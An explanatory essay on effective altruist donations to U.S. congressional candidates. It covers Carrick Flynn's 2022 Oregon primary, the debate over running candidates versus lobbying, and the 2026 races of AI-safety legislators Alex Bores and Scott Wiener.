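Young's estimate also depends on the forecast of Flynn's chance of winning. Carey thought the result showed that this chance had really been more like 10%. If it would have been 5% without the spending, the money raised it by 5 percentage points, at a cost of $325 million per expected seat. The spending may even have done harm. One person wrote on Twitter that getting a Flynn flyer several times a week for months had made them "100% sure" not to vote for him. People who complain online are a poor sample of voters,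 and Young still thought the spending had helped overall, because nobody would have known who Flynn was without it.

### Research on early money

Flynn's supporters had some academic research on their side. Bonica (2016), in *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success*, found that the candidate who raised the most money won 79% of contested congressional primaries. A model based on candidates' experience, education and occupation, adjusted for ideology and district, predicted the winner only 58% of the time. Case and Porter (2025), in *Conceptualizing and measuring early campaign fundraising in congressional elections*, studied primaries for open House seats from 2010 to 2020. Based on the money in candidates' first quarterly reports, the predicted chance of winning was 8% for those one standard deviation below average and 56% for those one standard deviation above it.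 Based on the money raised by nine months before the primary, the chances were 14% and 43%.

Flynn looked very strong by the first of these measures, because he raised $430,000 in his first ten days. Bonica found that graduates of elite law schools, the best early fundraisers in the study, raised an average of $145,726 from individual donors in their first ninety days. Flynn had nothing by the second measure, because he entered the race only three and a half months before the vote.

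Neither study shows that money causes victory. One commenter under Eth's post pointed out that early donations may just reflect which candidates can attract support. The candidates in Bonica's study relied at first on money from friends and colleagues, and party leaders and other donors then treated their success as a sign of viability. Flynn's early donors were mostly people elsewhere in the country who shared his concern about pandemics, so their gifts were weak evidence of what Oregonians thought of him. Bonica also counted only what candidates raised themselves, so the 79% figure can't be used to predict the effect of $10 million spent by a super PAC.

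### The advertisements against Salinas

After the vote, _pk asked whether Forum members were proud of Protect Our Future's late attacks on Salinas. Lukas Finnveden checked the four sources cited in one advertisement that called her a drug company lobbyist. The first reported that she had worked for a chemical manufacturers' trade association for a year in the 1990s. The second, cited for the lobbying claim, described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions and other left-leaning groups. The third was about insurers' rising drug costs and did not mention her. The fourth was a full list of contributors to her campaigns.

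The closest thing Finnveden found to a basis for the advertisement was Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription drug benefits. It had been one of her eleven lobbying clients in 2014 and gave her $250 in 2018. Finnveden judged the advertisement "very misleading". A member who had first thought _pk was exaggerating now agreed and did not want to be associated with such claims, but wondered whether effective altruists would have to accept them as normal in American politics. Another commenter saw no need to, suspected that hired consultants had done their usual job without supervision, and suggested that a reputation for never running misleading attacks might be an advantage. Young thought the damage to reputation and future cooperation outweighed any benefit.

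The attacks probably had little benefit. Willamette Week reported that they "failed to make a dent". Shortly before the attacks, while Salinas was advertising on abortion rights, the Supreme Court's draft decision overturning *Roe v. Wade* leaked. Protect Our Future responded with the story of Flynn's late mother, who had to enter a care home when she became pregnant, and who suffered abuse. The newspaper called the response ineffective and confusing.

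### Would Flynn have won in November?

Salinas then faced Mike Erickson, a wealthy Republican who paid for part of his own campaign. Before the vote, the Cook Political Report rated the seat a toss-up. Greenough complained that Democrats who had given heavily in the spring to answer the attacks had less left for the autumn, though she thought the effect was small compared with the large PACs' spending. Salinas won narrowly. She led by 2.4 points when a Forum member posting as alexrichard wrote about the race during the count.

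In that post, alexrichard noted that Metaculus had put Flynn's chance of winning the seat only slightly below his chance of winning the primary. Forecasters had apparently thought he would very likely win the general election if he won the nomination. Since Flynn had lost the primary despite his money, alexrichard thought he would probably have lost in November too, even if Salinas had never run.

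The first point is sound, but the second is overstated. Bonica found that general elections depend mainly on a district's partisan balance and that strong fundraising adds at most a few percentage points. Most Democrats would have voted for Flynn as their party's nominee, and a few extra points would have mattered in a race this close. His unpopularity might have lost him as many points. Even odds seem fairer than Young's 80%, and using them raises the estimate from $65 million to $104 million per expected seat.

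### Flynn's own account

Flynn has given few public accounts of his campaign. He gave one shortly before the vote, in a 25-minute telephone interview with Willamette Week (*Carrick Flynn Says He's No Instrument of Crypto Cash*), two weeks after declining the newspaper's endorsement interview. He called campaign finance "a bad system" and offered to help reform it. He distinguished companies that buy influence over policy from groups that find and publicise candidates who already share their aims. When the reporters asked whether one man's spending on his behalf was good for democracy, he said that his message was resonating.

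Flynn estimated that he had knocked on somewhat fewer than 500 doors in three months. Snyder-Beattie had expected early donations to free at least 250 hours of Flynn's time. If they did, Flynn spent few of those hours knocking on doors.

The interview also covered one of the misstatements Eth had in mind. On a podcast, Flynn had discussed the northern spotted owl, whose protection restricted logging in Oregon, and expressed some sympathy for Timber Unity, a group that had blocked climate legislation in the state. Environmental groups condemned him. Flynn told Willamette Week that he was "emphatically not" a Timber Unity supporter and had been talking about what conservation did to the economy of towns like the one he grew up in. He said the newspaper had misunderstood him entirely, and described himself as someone willing to upend his life to do whatever helped people most.

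After the primary, Flynn talked to Filan for about an hour and twenty minutes, mostly about pandemic policy and semiconductor manufacturing, in an episode of *The Filan Cabinet* dated 18 September (Filan, 2022). Filan asked whether the result had surprised him and whether to expect another campaign, but the published description doesn't give his answers.

Flynn gave $2,900 to Salinas's general election campaign. When he announced the gift, he wrote that he had earned less than $45,000 the previous year and believed she would do "an excellent job". He asked others to donate and promised to help get out the vote. Ballotpedia lists no later candidacy for him.

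## Should people worried about pandemics and AI try to win elections?

Flynn's defeat left open whether effective altruists should try again with a better candidate. Some Forum members wanted more of the movement's own people in Congress. Others preferred to support any politician who took its concerns seriously, to lobby sitting members, or to stay out of elections. The debate was first about pandemics, and it resumed in 2025 over AI, when two state legislators who had written AI safety bills ran for the House.

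### The case against holding office

In July 2022 iamasockpuppet, who doubted that Flynn could have got the pandemic plan passed, also argued in *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* that few American voters think much about the movement's causes. When Pew asked people what mattered most, at most 2% named foreign policy of any kind, and at most 1% named advances in computers and technology. Voters' lack of interest helps lobbyists, because nobody has organised against preventing pandemics. The post called this "pulling the rope sideways", meaning that while left and right pull against each other, a small group can move policy in a direction that neither side is resisting.

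A candidate gives up that advantage, because members of Congress vote on every bill and so have to take sides on taxes and abortion as well. iamasockpuppet estimated that only about 3% of effective altruists were right-wing, and that almost all lived in districts only a Democrat could win. Electing effective altruists would therefore turn the movement into a faction of the Democratic Party. Republicans would be less willing to join it or work with it, and rival candidates would have a reason to look for damaging information about it. Yet most laws need support from both parties. Between 2000 and 2022, Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency together for only four years, and could overcome a filibuster in just one of them.

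One commenter replied that this was an argument against seeking power as a movement, which the commenter agreed was a terrible idea. An individual effective altruist could still run as a conventional politician, vote with the party, and push hard on pandemics or AI when they came up. The commenter added that people who favoured such candidates were keener on Republicans than on Democrats, for the reasons in the post, and expected results over decades. iamasockpuppet, who had no objection to individuals running, answered that the national press had covered Flynn's campaign as the movement's own. That was fair, given where his money and many of his volunteers came from, and the commenter had defended a different kind of campaign.

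Another commenter pointed out that attacks would come from the left too, since most of these candidates would face Democrats in primaries. Senator Elizabeth Warren had endorsed Salinas and criticised Flynn over his crypto backing. If progressives came to dislike effective altruism, it would struggle to recruit at universities. One person who had dismissed the partisan risk later edited their comment to say they had dismissed it too quickly, because they expected a period of Republican dominance.

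### Lobbying instead

In July, commenters argued again about whether a lobbying office, which _pk had proposed, could replace a committed member of Congress. This time the argument was about "pork", the local projects that members insert into spending bills. One commenter imagined Flynn refusing to vote for a budget without AI safety funding when Democrats had a narrow majority and needed him. iamasockpuppet replied that the groups that benefit from pork get it by lobbying and very rarely hold office. The first commenter thought legislators initiated it because they want something to show their constituents.

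If the commenter was right, pandemic prevention is harder to lobby for than a bridge, because a member gets little local credit for an outbreak that never happens. That is a good reason to want a member who cares about the subject anyway, but not necessarily a new one. Party leaders control most of what reaches the House floor, and in 2017 and 2018 they did not bring up a single bill under rules that let members amend it freely. Leaders also often bypass committees, which limits what can be achieved by working with committee chairs. One person who replied suggested finding a champion among members who already had influence, which would avoid both the election and the long wait for seniority. Guarding Against Pandemics, the group run by Bankman-Fried's brother, had endorsed five sitting Republicans, so a champion could come from either party. Nobody in the discussion could show that this approach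 had worked.

A commenter who had grown up around politics wanted the movement to consider not funding candidates. Politicians trade votes, compromise and change their minds, so donors cannot calculate what a seat will achieve. The commenter thought backing a candidate was closer to "informed voting" than to effective altruism. They recommended lobbying instead, though lobbyists depend on the same politicians.

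### Whom would the member represent?

Flynn's rivals had a different complaint, that one billionaire from outside Oregon should not have so much influence over who represents it. People who defended the spending because it raised Flynn's chance of winning can't also say that it didn't influence the district's choice, even though voters were free to reject him and did.

A member who is an effective altruist may also have divided loyalties, because effective altruists try to give weight to people abroad and to future generations, while a district elects someone to look after its own residents. These interests mostly coincide on pandemics, since an outbreak would kill Oregonians too. The conflict is sharper if the member withholds votes to get money for AI safety, because that uses the district's bargaining power for something few of its voters have asked for. This objection gets stronger the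 more effective the tactic is, but a candidate can largely meet it by telling voters about the plan beforehand.

Flynn's career was largely in AI governance, but his supporters promoted him as a pandemic candidate, which is one reason _pk doubted his expertise. Another critic, iamasockpuppet, thought Flynn had been perfectly honest about his beliefs and affiliations, but could find no discussion during the campaign of any of the movement's causes except biosecurity, and no case of a voter or journalist asking him about one. Flynn's AI work was on the public record, but a voter who followed only the campaign would have learned little about what he might do about AI in Congress.

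FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Prosecutors said he had spent customers' deposits on political donations, among other things. During the campaign, people had worried about relying on one donor mainly because of how it looked to voters. Now they also had to ask where a donor's money came from and whether it would last. The hope that his spending would draw other candidates to pandemic prevention had also depended on his fortune lasting.

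### The estimate for Alex Bores

On 20 October 2025 Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, announced that he was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models follow safety plans and report dangerous incidents. The governor signed an amended version that December. On the day of the announcement Eric Neyman, who had been writing about political donations for several years, published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and planned to donate the legal maximum, by then $7,000 for the primary and general election together.

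Neyman started from the price of a vote. He guessed that $300 of advertising would win Bores one more vote, and that there was a 1.6% chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes. An extra $300,000 would buy those 1,000 votes and turn the narrow losses into wins:

$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $190,000 per percentage point

He thought money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much, because a large opening total attracts endorsements. He then raised his cost estimate by about a tenth, because donations to Bores might provoke spending against Bores. The result was $85,000 per point. At that rate a whole victory would cost $8.5 million, about a sixth of the bar Snyder-Beattie had set for Flynn.

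The benefit was a reduction in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Neyman thought that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the risk from AI by 5 percentage points. He credited Congress with 10% of the government's influence, guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later become a senator or cabinet secretary:

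0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

For comparison, he guessed that $8.5 million could start about ten careers in AI governance, which he expected to do substantially less good.

The 2% is the hardest figure to defend, because it has to measure the difference between Bores and whoever would otherwise hold the seat. The favourite was Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Donors to Flynn had faced the same problem with Salinas, and Bores's donors can give the same answer. Bores had made AI safety his first priority and used a good deal of political capital to get the bill a vote, which is more than a co-sponsor does. Even so, Lasher's record makes the gap smaller than it would be if he opposed regulation.

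Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the first half of the model, which estimates the cost of changing the result. Dickens found its structure very reasonable but replaced most of the single guesses with ranges. The middle half of the resulting estimates ran from $36,000 to $380,000 per point, an elevenfold spread, compared with about fourfold in Neyman's version. Most of the uncertainty came from the price of a vote. In fifteen minutes of searching, Dickens had found one study of 1990s elections that put it at $145 and a trial of campaign mail that implied an implausibly low price. Dickens also suspected that the model allowed too little for opposing money, and noted that it covers only winning the seat. It is harder to estimate what a representative then does to lower the risk.

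Neyman's appeal for Bores avoided several faults that people had found in the appeal for Flynn. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised how the community decided in 2022, commented on a draft. Neyman called Bores an underdog, said he worried that readers would be more reluctant to share arguments against donating than arguments for it, and asked them to comment or email him. He told anyone who felt rushed to wait, although he thought a later gift would do about 20% less good. But he was still asking for up to $7,000 on the day many readers first heard of Bores, and he apologised for that.

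### Donations and government careers

Political donations are public, and many people who work on AI safety may want jobs in government. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, which Neyman recommended to his readers, includes a story of someone who missed an important political appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The effect seemed much weaker for ordinary civil service jobs. The post estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats made it about 20% harder to get such a job under the Trump administration, which was reportedly screening for loyalty even where the law forbids it. The post advises most people who are seriously considering policy careers not to donate, and most technical researchers not to worry.

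Neyman reached a similar view by comparing the good a donation does with the good a donor might do in a government job. He thought a typical technical researcher had a 5% to 10% chance of wanting such a job, and would do 1% to 3% as much good there as Bores would in Congress. The product is at most 0.3%, below his 2% threshold for not donating. For governance researchers, the threshold was 1% and the chance of wanting a government job was much higher, so he said the decision was close.

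These drawbacks are a version of the partisan problem that iamasockpuppet described, and they arise even if the movement never runs its own candidate. They mostly affect the people who know most about policy, whose judgement of candidates would be especially useful.

### The race in Manhattan

In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed strict AI regulation, named Bores as its first target. Its funders included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (April 2026), Neyman argued that the group was targeting Bores mainly to make other politicians afraid to regulate AI. He thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favourable national coverage, and he now put Bores's chance of winning at 30%.

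Neyman also cut his estimate of what a donation would do. A $3,500 gift would now win about five votes and add a little over 0.01 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning, or nearly $35 million per expected victory. Donations no longer had the signalling value they had early in the race, and outside groups were spending far more than he had expected. Neyman still thought it was the best available donation for making AI go well, but he publicly told donors that their money was worth about a quarter as much as in October. In the Flynn race, specialists had reportedly kept similar doubts off the Forum.

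Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026, by about 35% to 39%. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that super PACs favouring AI safety had spent $19 million for him and Leading the Future $8 million against him. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put the support at more than $18 million, including about $12 million from Public First Action, a network with ties to the AI company Anthropic. Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help Lasher.

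Bores lost by roughly 4,000 of about 100,000 votes. At five votes per $3,500, closing that gap would have taken about 800 more donations of that size. The result was outside the 1,000-vote margin on which Neyman's case depended, but Neyman had always said that Bores would probably lose, so we can learn little about the estimate from one defeat. We also can't tell from it whether Neyman allowed enough for opposing money, because Leading the Future, which said it was punishing Bores for the RAISE Act, might have spent the $8 million however much donors gave Bores.

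Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, told Politico that the loss was "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Both views have some merit. One person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, which suggests that the intimidation had not gone well. But Neyman had argued in April that legislators would draw a very different lesson from a 1-point win than from a 1-point loss. By that standard the defeat mattered, even if the attacks had won Bores votes.

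The fight is also relevant to iamasockpuppet's argument that candidates create opponents where none existed. Leading the Future formed in August 2025, two months before Bores entered the race. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that its founders were reacting to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. If so, lobbying was enough to create organised opposition, and staying out of elections would not have kept AI safety uncontroversial. Pandemic prevention has no comparable industry against it, so the argument for avoiding partisan fights remains stronger there.

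### Kaufman's rule and the Wiener race

Jeff Kaufman donated to Flynn and, four years later, to Bores. He wrote in June 2026 that Flynn had lost "not for lack of funding", and that the main lesson for him was to find out early whether a candidate appeals to voters. He considers earlier success in a local election very valuable evidence of that appeal, and was glad that Bores had already won a seat in the state legislature. He now plans to make political donations his main form of giving. He adds to Shu's point about contribution limits that much of the other money available for reducing AI risk is in charitable accounts that cannot legally give to candidates.

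Ian Turner, another Forum member, avoids such donations because outsiders can't tell which adviser to trust. GiveWell, which recommends charities, publishes its reasoning, and Turner had checked parts of it. But he argued that much of the important information in politics is private, and that an adviser with many followers would become a target for political operatives. Kaufman answered that evaluation is hard in every field and that he follows the recommendations of a working group Neyman had set up. That doesn't address Turner's point about the difficulty of checking political advice. Neyman had written that he could say little about most other political opportunities because they were sensitive, and Shu's disclosure about the 2021 post appeared in the same discussion a week later.

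A commenter called ScienceMon objected that people throughout history have believed the best thing for the world was to put their own group in power. Kaufman said he was giving to members of both parties who would work to reduce risks from AI and pandemics, and did not see how they were his group. Most of the recipients so far had been Democrats. After the primary, Manuel Allgaier calculated that the super PACs had spent about $270 for every vote cast, and asked whether this changed anyone's mind about such donations.

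Two days after the Bores appeal, Neyman published another appeal, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025). Wiener, a California state senator, was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. He had written SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Neyman ranked him slightly below Bores, mainly because he was less sure that Wiener would keep AI safety a priority. Pelosi endorsed Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded on 4 November 2026, when Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

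The two races fit Kaufman's rule, since both men had won state elections and both did much better than Flynn. But Lasher was also a state legislator and had the support of the retiring congressman, so a local record may make a candidate competitive without deciding who wins. The races also show that a candidate can campaign openly on AI safety and get a large share of the vote, which Flynn's race had not tested. They don't show that the issue wins votes, and in a poll that Rogelberg cited, AI came 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters.

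Other lessons from Oregon remain untested. Bores had more outside money behind him than Flynn did, and about two-thirds of it came from one network, but the industry's attacks gave him a ready answer to questions about who was paying. A candidate with the same money who wasn't attacked by the industry might still have Flynn's problem. Neyman chose Bores and Wiener for the bills they had already written as legislators, so their results are little evidence for or against Daniel Eth's claim that many ordinary effective altruists could win a seat after a few years of local work.
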